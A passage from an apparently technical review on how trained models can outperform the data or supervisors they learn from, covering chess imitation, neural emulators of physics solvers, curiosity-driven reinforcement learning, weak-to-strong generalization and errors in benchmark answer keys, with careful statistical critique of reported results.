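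At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. At higher temperatures, they no longer exceeded the highest rating in their training data. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature.

To find out where the gain came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at low temperature. For each of its moves, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish, a strong chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low-temperature moves raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 39.95%. Most of the gain came from a few positions, some with gains of more than 5 points. The model also chose the move Stockfish rated highest 29.6% of the time at low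 temperature, compared with 22.6% at a temperature of 1. These results fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

#### Why the 1500 model did not improve

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games of players rated up to 1500 were not diverse enough. They think a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They measured diversity by how evenly players spread their moves over the legal options in the same position. Diversity was highest in the games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in those of players rated up to 1500.

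The measurement supports the explanation but does not prove it. It covers only positions that occur more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, which leaves out most of the middle game, where many games are decided. It also compares only three models. The 1000 and 1300 models ended up at about the same level, which would also happen if a network of this size could play only so well without a board. Simulations provide better evidence for the role of diversity because researchers can vary it directly. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of individual error in data labeled by five artificial experts, the trained model beat the best expert only if the experts differed enough and the temperature was low.

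#### What the ratings show about human players

Each chess model's rating comes from 300 games against Stockfish, 100 at each of three reduced strengths. None of the models played against a person. To place those versions of Stockfish on the Lichess scale, the researchers had them play several hundred games against Maia bots, networks trained to imitate human players of particular strengths. The weakest version was rated 1552, give or take 45 points.

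The comparison with people is therefore indirect, made through two kinds of program. It is valid only if a model that does well against a weakened engine also does well against people whom the engine would beat. That may not be true, because a weakened engine makes different mistakes from a human beginner, and a model could be unusually good or bad at exploiting the engine's mistakes.

The 1000 model's 450-point lead would remain large even if its rating were 100 points too high. Its expected score against the lower-rated player would fall from about 93% to about 88%. The 1300 model leads by only about 200 points, which corresponds to a score of 76%, and the same error would remove about half of that lead. Games against people would settle whether the ratings are too high. Such games are feasible, since *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) describes a chess network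 by Ruoss and colleagues that earned a grandmaster-level rating by playing people online.

Even if the ratings are accurate, the models did not discover anything that was missing from the games. Zhang and colleagues say the effect removes errors and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. Low temperature also makes a model copy the players less faithfully, because it nearly always plays the most popular move, while real players vary. If the aim was a realistic sparring partner for beginners, the target was the players' actual level, and a 1000 model that plays at 1500 has missed it.

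### Combining what different experts know

Voting cannot correct a misconception that most experts share. A model can still learn the truth if the people who know it write about the subject more often than others do. This case requires dropping the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

Suppose a test is half law and half medicine. A lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% in the other, so both score 70%. If they answer equal shares of both fields, a perfect imitator also scores 70%. If each of them instead gives 80% of the answers in their own field, the imitator scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, even at a temperature of 1. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both in this way only if

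average of [ (score of a − score of b) · (share of answers by a − share of answers by b) ] > 0

The expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who answers it. In simulations, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model came close to 100% when there were enough experts who mostly wrote about what they knew.

A model can also combine facts known to different experts. Suppose one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born. Neither can say where the book's author was born, but a model trained on text from both might. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts that one expert could have worked out alone. On questions that needed two experts, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from simple word associations. Rewording the training texts in varied ways raised the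 score to 37%. When the model could write down the intermediate fact before answering, it got more than 60% right.

Combining recalled facts is therefore hard for a model of this size unless it can reason in writing. All these experiments used invented facts and simulated experts, which makes the causes clear but gives little evidence of how much each mechanism contributes in a model trained on real text.

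### Models that cannot copy a program's errors

Voting helps only when errors vary, either between experts or from one answer to the next. A physics program makes the same errors every time, so a model that imitates it cannot average them out. The model can still beat the program if its structure prevents it from learning those errors.

Engineers simulate air, water or heat with programs called solvers, which divide space into a grid and compute each moment from the one before. A coarse solver saves time by accepting larger errors. Researchers often train a neural network, called an emulator, to predict a solver's next step, because the network can run faster. Koehler and Thuerey (2025), in *Neural Emulator Superiority*, trained emulators only on the output of coarse solvers and then compared both with a more accurate solution. They define a superiority ratio for each number of steps t:

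ratio(t) = emulator's error after t steps / coarse solver's error after t steps

Both errors are distances from the accurate solution. A ratio below 1 means that the emulator has beaten the solver it learned from.

#### An example with a moving wave

The simplest case is advection, in which a steady flow carries a pattern along, as a constant wind carries smoke. The pattern should move without changing shape. Any pattern is a sum of waves of different lengths, so it is enough to check each wave. The coarse solver flattens waves and moves them too slowly, and these errors are worst for short waves.

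The emulator in this example is a simple rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

next value at a point = a · current value there + b · current value at the upstream neighbour

Koehler and Thuerey fit the two numbers to the solver's output for a single wavelength. Take a flow that moves half a grid cell per step and a training wave 20 cells long. Their formulas then give a = 0.51 and b = 0.47, with these results after one step:

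| | Exact solution | Coarse solver | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-cell wave (training): height kept | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| 20-cell wave (training): cells moved | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5-cell wave (test): height kept | 100% | 70% | 79% |
| 5-cell wave (test): cells moved | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

On the training wave, the emulator copies the solver exactly, including its errors. On the shorter wave, it is closer to the truth than the solver in both height and distance, with superiority ratios of 0.70 and 0.12 respectively. The solver computes all the new values together from a system of equations, and its errors on short waves depend on that structure. The emulator's two-number rule cannot reproduce the solver's behaviour across all wavelengths. The rule was fitted to a long wave, which the solver handles well, and it is more accurate on short waves than the solver is.

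The advantage therefore comes from the choice of rule. A standard solver has the same form as the emulator and would use a = b = 0.5 here. An emulator trained on that solver's output recovers those values exactly, so the ratio is 1. The standard solver is also a stronger baseline. Within the range of flow speeds where it is stable, the emulator trained on the coarse solver almost never beat it on waves longer than four cells. Part of the emulator's success is that its designers gave it the form of a better method than the one that produced its data.

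#### When the advantage holds

The emulator stops outperforming the solver if its training data contain too many of the solver's errors. Koehler and Thuerey tested this with a wave that repeats five times across the grid. The ratio of the emulator's error to the solver's was 0.57 after training on only the longest wave, 0.81 after training on the five longest, 1.00 after the seven longest and 2.30 after the 20 longest.

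The wavelengths at which an emulator beats its solver depend on where the solver is inaccurate. For advection and the spread of heat, the emulators beat the solver on waves shorter than those in training. For the Poisson equation, which describes steady states such as electric potentials, the coarse solver was an iterative procedure stopped early. Stopping early leaves most of the solver's error in long waves, and the emulator's advantage was mainly on those waves.

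The effect also occurs in neural networks with around 30,000 parameters. When the test used the same kind of starting pattern as the training, nearly every type of network began slightly worse than the solver but overtook it after several steps, because the network's errors grew more slowly. When the test included shorter waves than the training, only a convolutional network, which computes each new value from nearby points, kept the advantage. Restricting it to the right range of nearby points helped further, because a wider range gave it more capacity to learn the solver's errors. In another experiment, a network trained on smooth waves predicted the movement of shock fronts better than the solver it imitated, but only for a limited number of steps.

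In his doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), Köhler gives three conditions for an emulator to outperform the solver it imitates. The emulator's structure must differ from the solver's pattern of errors, the test must differ from the training, and the solver must be inaccurate enough to leave room for improvement. The result is therefore much narrower than a claim that networks generally correct their training data. Koehler and Thuerey themselves cite work by Mohan and colleagues (2024), in which networks learned the flaws of the simulations they trained on.

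#### How the usual score hides the improvement

Many tests compare an emulator with the same coarse solver that produced its training data. This has the same flaw as scoring a student by its agreement with a fallible teacher. In the wave example, an emulator that keeps 79% of the height would be given an error of 9 points because the solver keeps 70%, although the true figure is 100%. Koehler and Thuerey point out that such a test penalises the better emulator.

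The flaw is often easier to fix in physics than elsewhere, because researchers can run a more accurate solver to get an independent measure. Köhler objects to published benchmarks that supply fixed data without a separate, more accurate reference, because researchers cannot use them to tell whether an emulator has learned the physics or only the solver's mistakes.

### Learners that explore or receive rewards

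The remaining assumption is that the model learns only from the experts' behaviour. Researchers can also train it with reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a game or simulation and adjusts its behaviour to collect more rewards. The model may then find strategies that no expert showed it.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, tried this on six Atari games. The expert was a program they had trained on the games' real scores, and the demonstrations covered only a tenth of one life in each game. The learner never received the game's score. It got an imitation reward for behaving like the expert, a curiosity reward for events that a model trained on the demonstrations predicted badly, and an exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The researchers also tested learners with only some of these rewards:

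| Rewards during training | Average score, as a multiple of the expert's | Games in which the learner beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 of 6 |
| Imitation and exploration | 0.64 | 2 of 6 |
| Imitation and curiosity | 3.50 | 4 of 6 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 of 6 |
| Curiosity and exploration | 4.71 | 5 of 6 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 of 6 |

Curiosity accounts for most of the result. Even with no reward for imitation, the learner scored almost five times as much as the expert, though the demonstrations still shaped what counted as surprising. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method works partly because these games reward players for reaching new situations. In tasks where it is safer to stay with the familiar, curiosity could lower performance. They found smaller gains in simulated robot control.

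The average also doesn't show how widely the results varied between games. The full method scored 11.3 times as much as the expert in Qbert but only 1.13 times as much in StarGunner. In StarGunner, the standard deviation over ten runs was larger than the average score, so the sixth win could easily be due to chance.

Beating a mediocre expert is much less surprising if the learner receives the real reward. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) gave their learner the game's rewards and recordings of the situations an expert encountered, but not the expert's actions. The learner works out which actions the expert probably took, and relies on the expert less when it estimates from its own experience that it can do better. It beat the expert by a large margin in three simplified Atari games, while three methods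 that only imitate did not.

The expert in this experiment was a standard reinforcement learning program whose training the researchers had stopped early. With more training, the same program would have outscored the expert without any demonstrations, so the learner's lead over the expert does not show that imitation helped. A fairer baseline is the standard program trained for the same number of steps as the learner. The learner scored 24 to 130% higher than this baseline in four of five games, and this is the part of its gain that the demonstrations can explain. In the fifth game, Freeway, the standard program quickly learned to play well on its own, and the demonstrations made almost no difference.

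## Students that exceed a weak supervisor and the expected ceiling

A distilled student is usually the same size as its teacher or smaller. AI safety researchers also study the reverse, in which a capable model learns from a much weaker one. They expect that people will one day have to train AI systems on tasks no person can judge reliably, and want to know whether such a system would pick up its supervisors' mistakes. The supervisor is the baseline, and a second reference, a model trained on correct answers, is the expected ceiling. Most students score between the two, but a few have scored above both.

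### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their experiment needs three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small model that the researchers fine-tune on correct labels. It then labels new examples, and some of its labels are wrong.
- The strong student is a large model that they fine-tune on the supervisor's labels.
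- The ceiling is another copy of the large model, which they fine-tune on correct labels.

They score the student by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports an experiment on science questions in which the supervisor got 83.8% right, the student got 88.6%, and the ceiling was 93.5%. The student therefore recovered 4.8 of the 9.7 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, a PGR of 49%.

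Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

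| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | a term that rewards confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
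| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | extra training on the text of the replies: 10 to 20 points |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but that alone doesn't show they learned much from the labels. In chess, some students beat very weak supervisors but did worse than the same large model had done before any fine-tuning on puzzles.

The confidence term mixes the supervisor's label with the student's current answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student leans towards "yes". The method rounds the student's answer up to 1. With equal weights, the new training target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep its answer. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the label, and does harm otherwise.

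EleutherAI, an open-model research group, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The PGR was positive on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, all three models scored above 0.999 out of 1, so there was no gap to recover. The group also tried to improve the students with several methods, such as retraining them on their own labels or dropping suspicious labels, but none helped consistently. The confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a benefit. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at about this scale.

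### Why a student can be better than its labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes two ways a student can become better than its labels. The student can correct wrong labels, and it can do well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

A student can correct its supervisor's errors when similar examples mostly have correct labels. Suppose a dataset contains ten rewordings of one question, and the supervisor answers eight of them correctly. A student that treats rewordings alike has to give all ten the same answer, and it fits the most labels by giving the right one. It then disagrees with its supervisor on two questions and is right on both. This resembles the majority vote among chess players, except that the vote is among similar questions. It also fails when the majority is wrong, so if the supervisor answers only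 two of the ten correctly, the student gets all ten wrong.

Film reviews illustrate the second effect, coverage expansion. Suppose a supervisor labels only reviews that contain an obvious word such as "terrible". Some of these reviews also mention that the writer walked out early. A student that understands more of the text can learn from them that walking out is a bad sign, and can then judge reviews without any obvious word. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes much of the student's gain to such overlap points, which contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and one only the student can use.

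For both effects, Lang and colleagues assume that the student treats neighbours alike, and that examples with a wrong label or none have many neighbours with correct labels. A large model could in principle memorise every exception, but the students that Burns and colleagues trained mostly did not. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit them. When the researchers varied the kind of errors in the labels, students did better with errors that were harder to imitate.

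### The disagreement bound

If the student improves by refusing to copy errors, its disagreement with the supervisor might reveal how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain assumptions it does:

**student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement**

All three quantities are averages of squared differences. The two errors use the differences between a model's predictions and the true values, and the disagreement uses the differences between the student's predictions and the supervisor's.

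For example, suppose two flats of the same size, age and location are each worth 500,000 euros, and the supervisor values them at 400,000 and 800,000. In units of 100,000 euros, its errors are −1 and +3, so its mean squared error is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. The student's inputs are the same for both flats, so it has to predict the same price for both, and 600,000 fits the labels best. Each prediction differs from its label by 2, so the mean squared disagreement is 4. The bound limits the student's mean squared error to 5 − 4 = 1. Its actual error is also 1, because both predictions are 100,000 euros too high.

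The proof treats each set of predictions as a point in space. The student can reach only some of the points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The theorem assumes that the true values are also reachable and that the reachable set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The set is convex if developers retrain only the last, linear layer of a network. From the student's point, the directions to the supervisor and to the truth then form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them, which gives the bound.

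Disagreement between two models doesn't normally show which one is right, so the result depends on its assumptions. Charikar and colleagues showed this in a simulation by having the better model supervise the worse one. The disagreement then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. Using the bound therefore requires already having good reason to believe that the student can represent the truth.

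On real data, the bound was more useful for ranking supervisors than as a guarantee. In a test on how readily molecules dissolve in fat, subtracting the disagreement from one supervisor's error gave a bound of 0.90, but the student's error was 1.07. For solubility in water, the bound was −0.89, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's error was 1.39. The exact bound requires unlimited data and a student that can represent the truth perfectly. The version for realistic conditions adds error terms, which were clearly not small here. Still, choosing the supervisor with the lowest calculated bound led to the best student on two of three datasets.

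#### A more accurate supervisor can be a worse one

In the example of the flats, the student also inherited only the part of the supervisor's error that it could represent. It copied the average error of +1 but could not represent the difference between the errors on the two flats. Now suppose a second supervisor values both flats at 700,000. Its average squared error is 4, so it is more accurate than the first supervisor. But its student can copy it perfectly and so also has an error of 4, while the first supervisor's student has an error of 1.

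*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) warns developers choosing among several supervisors that neither the supervisors' accuracies nor the correlations between their errors are enough to choose well, because the student learns only the part of each error that it can represent.

### When the student copies its supervisor

Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers numerical predictions such as prices. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extended it to classification with the usual training loss. They also relaxed the requirement of a convex set by letting the student be a weighted average of several models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

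Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make weaker assumptions about classifiers and get a range that allows for failure:

supervisor's error − C · √disagreement ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C · √disagreement

Errors and disagreement are measured as KL divergences, and C is a positive constant. If C is 1, the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. Yao and colleagues point out the paradox that the student can be much better than its supervisor only if the two disagree, but training works to reduce their disagreement.

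Burns and colleagues had seen this conflict in reward modelling. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy on correct labels often rose at first, then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping each run when its accuracy peaked would have added 15 points to the PGR. They called this "cheating" because finding the peak requires the correct labels. Stopping according to the weak labels added only about 5 points.

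A student can differ from its supervisor even if it is no larger and does not stop training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear models in which student and supervisor have the same capacity and training rule, and the student trains until it fits its labels exactly. Having few labelled examples can restrict the student to part of the supervisor's solution. As with repeated distillation, the student gains if the missing part is mostly noise.

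Theory also limits how well a student can do. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed simple networks with a fixed random first layer. For one family of tasks, and under an assumption about the randomness, the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, the fastest rate an earlier proof allows. If the supervisor's error falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the student's falls to a hundredth. A student's error can therefore approach zero only if its supervisor's does too. In other settings, they found smaller gains or none.

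A student can overcome a supervisor's random errors more easily than limits on what the supervisor can represent. In the linear models of *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out much of the random error. But if the supervisor cannot represent part of the task, its labels lead the student to discard that part too, even though the student could have learned it. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that confidently wrong labels are most harmful when the test data differ from the training data, and proposes using the supervisor's internal activity to decide which labels to trust.

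Burns and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to human supervisors. Future models may find human errors easy to imitate because they learn from so much human text, whereas the students in the study had never trained to predict a small model's mistakes. The language tasks may also have been too easy, since the large models had probably seen similar questions in training. To test this second concern, the researchers used an old image classifier to supervise a network that had learned from pictures without any labels. The student still did much better than its supervisor, so having seen the answers before cannot fully explain why students outperform their supervisors.

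### Scores above 100%

A PGR above 100% means a student trained on flawed labels beat a copy of the same model trained on correct ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports this in three of its four main experiments. The experiments used MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

Its method has two stages. In the first, the supervisor solves each training question ten times, and the researchers fine-tune the large model on the supervisor's solutions to the questions where enough of the ten answers agree. In the second, the resulting student solves the discarded questions, the researchers again keep the consistent answers, and they train a fresh copy of the large model on both sets. The second stage brings back hard questions that the first filtered out. Without it, a strict filter can leave the student worse than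 its supervisor. When the researchers kept only questions on which all ten answers agreed, the Llama 3 student scored 22.6% on MATH, and its supervisor scored 23.8%.

The table shows the best result in each experiment, with the student's lead over the ceiling converted into questions.

| Model and test | Supervisor | Ceiling | Best student | PGR | Lead over the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
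| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 126.83% | 11 of 500 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 121.28% | 10 of 500 |
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 80.36% | 81.50% | 120.50% | 15 of 1,319 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36% | 75.66% | 72.94% | 90.04% | −36 of 1,319 |

For the second experiment, the paper's text mistakenly reports 18.2% for the ordinary weak-to-strong student, with a PGR of 36.17%. A student at 18.2% would be worse than its supervisor and have a PGR of −60%. The paper's tables give 27.2%, which is consistent with the reported PGR.

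The three leads are small. On MATH, the student leads the DeepSeek ceiling by 2.2 points, and the ceiling's standard error (the typical amount a score would change with another random sample of questions) is about 1.8 points. On GSM8K, the Llama 3 student leads by 1.1 points, and the standard error is also 1.1. These are the errors of single scores, and a difference between two scores is usually less certain.

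McNemar's test would be stricter, but it requires the number of questions that only one of the two models got right. The 11-question lead on MATH would be significant at the usual 5% level only if that number were 25 or lower, for example 18 for the student and 7 for the ceiling. The number is probably higher, because the two models each solve about a fifth of the problems and were trained on different solutions.

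#### Small gaps

Rearranging the formula for PGR makes the effect of a narrow gap easy to see:

PGR = 1 + (student − ceiling) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A 2-point lead over the ceiling gives a PGR of 105% if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 40 points, 120% if it is 10, and 140% if it is 5. A smaller gap magnifies noise in the same way. If the DeepSeek scores on MATH varied independently, the standard error of the student's lead would be about 2.6 points. Dividing by the gap of 8.2 points gives 31 points of PGR, which is more than the 27 by which the student exceeded 100%.

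The ceiling is also a noisy measurement. If it had been one standard error higher, at 21.4%, the same student's PGR would have been 104%. In the one experiment with a wide gap, DeepSeek on GSM8K, no student reached the ceiling.

The researchers acknowledge that small gaps make PGR less reliable, and they retested the DeepSeek models on the full 5,000 MATH test questions. The headline student's PGR fell from 126.83% to 107.24%, mostly because its lead over the ceiling shrank from 2.2 points to 0.8. The researchers attribute the drop to the supervisor's lower score on the larger test, which widened the gap to 10.8 points, but that change alone would have lowered the PGR only to 120%. The 5,000 questions include the original 500, and on the other 4,500 the student led by only 28 questions, or 0.6 points.

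#### The best of many runs

The method has two thresholds, one for each stage, and the researchers tried 20 to 24 settings in each experiment. They scored all of them on the test questions and report the highest score as the main result. They mention no separate set for choosing between settings. This favours settings that did well on those questions by chance. They report the ceiling as a single run, so it had no such advantage.

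Averaging over all the two-stage settings in the paper's tables corrects for some of this selection. The average PGR is about 101% for DeepSeek on MATH, 86% for Llama 3 on MATH and 104% for Llama 3 on GSM8K. A typical student was therefore close to the ceiling, sometimes a little above it and sometimes below.

For DeepSeek on MATH, the 13 two-stage students averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The best of 13 random draws from such a distribution is, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is about 21.8%, which is the score of the reported winner. Some of the differences between students were not due to chance, since settings that did well on 500 questions also tended to do well on 5,000. But of the 13 students in the retest, including three that had only the first stage, seven had a PGR above 100% on the 500 questions and only three did on the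 5,000.

Selection is an even greater concern when PGR itself is the goal, as it was for Anthropic's automated researchers. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but to guard against selection, they kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of this process.

#### A ceiling is one way of training

Even a large and repeatable lead over the ceiling would not be a paradox, because the ceiling is the measured result of one training procedure, although Burns and colleagues describe it as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". Training on correct answers with a different procedure can give a very different ceiling. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports a ceiling on GSM8K of 80.36% when the training data included written-out steps and 30.93% when they contained only final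 answers. The students also depended on the steps. One that trained only on final answers scored 13.64%, below its supervisor's 14.6%.

The students in that paper may also have had better training material than their ceilings. Their supervisors were chat models that had already been trained extensively to explain solutions, while the large models had not. A student could pick up some of this skill from the chat models' solutions, but the ceiling had to learn from the solutions in the dataset. The filtering also changed which questions the student saw. To find out whether weak labels are as good as correct ones, researchers would have to train the ceiling on correct solutions to the same questions, written in the same style.

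Burns and colleagues made an adjustment of this kind in reward modelling. Extra training on the text of the replies improved the students, but it also improved models that learned from correct labels. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training before calculating the PGR. With the old ceiling, the score would have combined the gain from better use of weak labels with the gain from a better starting model.

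A ceiling also applies only to the kind of data on which researchers measure it. The best reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* slightly exceeded their ceiling on familiar data, but on new kinds of data they fell 5.45 points short of the new ceiling, a model trained on correct labels for that data. Weak supervision explained little of this gap, because models trained on correct labels from the original data still fell 5.22 points short.

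## Gold labels and human answers that are outscored

Most of the accuracies in the previous sections depend on an answer key. Researchers call its answers gold labels and treat them as correct, but people or programs produced them, and some are wrong. When a label is wrong, a model that answers the question correctly loses a point. A fully accurate model would therefore score below 100%, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the key can score higher.

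### Scores that are too high to be right

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 labels in a test are wrong. A solver that is always correct matches the other 940 and scores 94%. A model that scores 97% matches 970 labels, of which at most 940 are correct, so it has reproduced at least 30 of the wrong ones. In general:

**share of wrong labels reproduced ≥ score − (1 − share of labels that are wrong)**

The model's true accuracy is between 91% and 97%. It is 91% if the model reproduced all 60 wrong labels, and 97% if it reproduced 30 of them and answered the other 30 questions correctly. The perfect solver is more accurate in either case, but its score is 3 points lower.

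Several audits have measured how common such errors are. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten test sets, which people then checked. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-annotated part of MMLU by hand. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper about an Arabic language model, audited 15 Arabic test sets. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran an automated check on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers. The Decoder's article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on an audit by the research company FutureHouse of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection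 of very hard questions.

| Test set | Share of questions | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten common test sets, on average | at least 3.3% | wrong labels |
| MMLU | 6.5% | questions with any kind of error |
| 15 Arabic test sets | 5.3% (from 0.6% to 18.2%) | questions removed, about half of them for a wrong label |
| ImageNet | 12% | wrong labels, including those of images that show none of the 1,000 classes |
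| MedCalc | 26.6% | labels flagged as likely errors |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 29% | answers that are wrong or misleading according to published research |

Not all of these shares can be subtracted from 100% to get a ceiling, because a perfect solver loses a point on an ambiguous question only if it picks a defensible answer that differs from the gold label. The MedCalc figure comes from software, though physicians agreed with it in all seven cases they reviewed. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam.

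#### How corrected labels change a ranking

*Pervasive Label Errors* (2021) reported that correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. Wrong labels matter more once the models' errors become rare. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the task of choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. "Study", for instance, can mean an investigation or the report about it.

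They started from a test with 4,917 questions that other researchers had already corrected once. A panel of models flagged 363 labels, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently, without being told the old label. A sense became the new label if at least two of them chose it. This changed 211 labels, and the researchers removed 56 questions that had no agreed answer. They then scored the same stored answers against all three versions of the key:

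| Accuracy, % | Original labels | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| SANDWiCH, a system specialised in this task | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

SANDWiCH was about a point ahead on the original labels and is about 10 points behind on the corrected ones, though none of the answers changed.

The selection of questions favoured language models. The lexicographers saw only labels that differed from the answers of at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants, so a correction could raise GPT-5.5's score but hardly ever lower it. Claude Fable 5 is a useful check because it came out after the labels were flagged. The second correction raised its score by 3.3 points, nearly as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8, so GPT-5.5's role in the selection can't explain most of the gain.

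#### A classifier that reproduces ImageNet's errors

The new ImageNet labels let us calculate how many wrong labels a model must have reproduced. Excluding the images that show none of the classes leaves 48,114 images, of which 4,150 have a wrong original label. A model that labeled every image correctly would therefore match at most 91.4% of the original labels. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, matches 91.3%.

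EVA-02 gets about 3% of the correctly labelled images wrong, so to reach 91.3% it must have reproduced at least about 1,370 of the wrong labels. That is a third of them, and about as many as the 1,400 mislabelled images it classified correctly. The general-purpose model GPT-5.4 is much less accurate overall, with 78% on the new labels against EVA-02's 91%, but it is right on 44% of the mislabelled images, against EVA-02's 34%.

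The original labels can also be scored as if they were a model's answers. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) scored them against an earlier set of corrected labels and found that the best models had begun to outperform the originals. Against the more thorough labels by Volkov and colleagues, the original labels tie with EVA-02, at 91.37% and 91.38% respectively.

### Why models reproduce wrong labels

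Chance accounts for few of the matches. A model that gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of the key's errors, would reproduce about 3 of the 60 wrong labels in the first example. Reproducing 30 suggests that the model and the key share a source of error. That source could be leakage (discussed below), for instance if the test's answers were in the training data. But a model can also reproduce wrong labels without having seen them.

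The people who label a test set often label the training set too, with the same habits. In ImageNet, the label typically comes from the search query that found the image, even if something else is more prominent in it. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to guess which object the query was about. Research on word senses provides stronger evidence, because Philippov and colleagues changed only the training labels. They had GPT-5.5 relabel a standard training corpus and retrained three older systems on it. Accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points on test questions where the right sense was not the first one in the dictionary, and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. The original annotators had apparently chosen the first sense too often, and the systems had learned to do the same.

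Models can also share a misconception with the people who wrote a test. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that many answer keys in GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, treat processes such as depreciation as linear when they are exponential. A model trained on exercises that take the same shortcut could give the same wrong answer. Some questions are hard for everyone. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, all ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested were right less than half the time.

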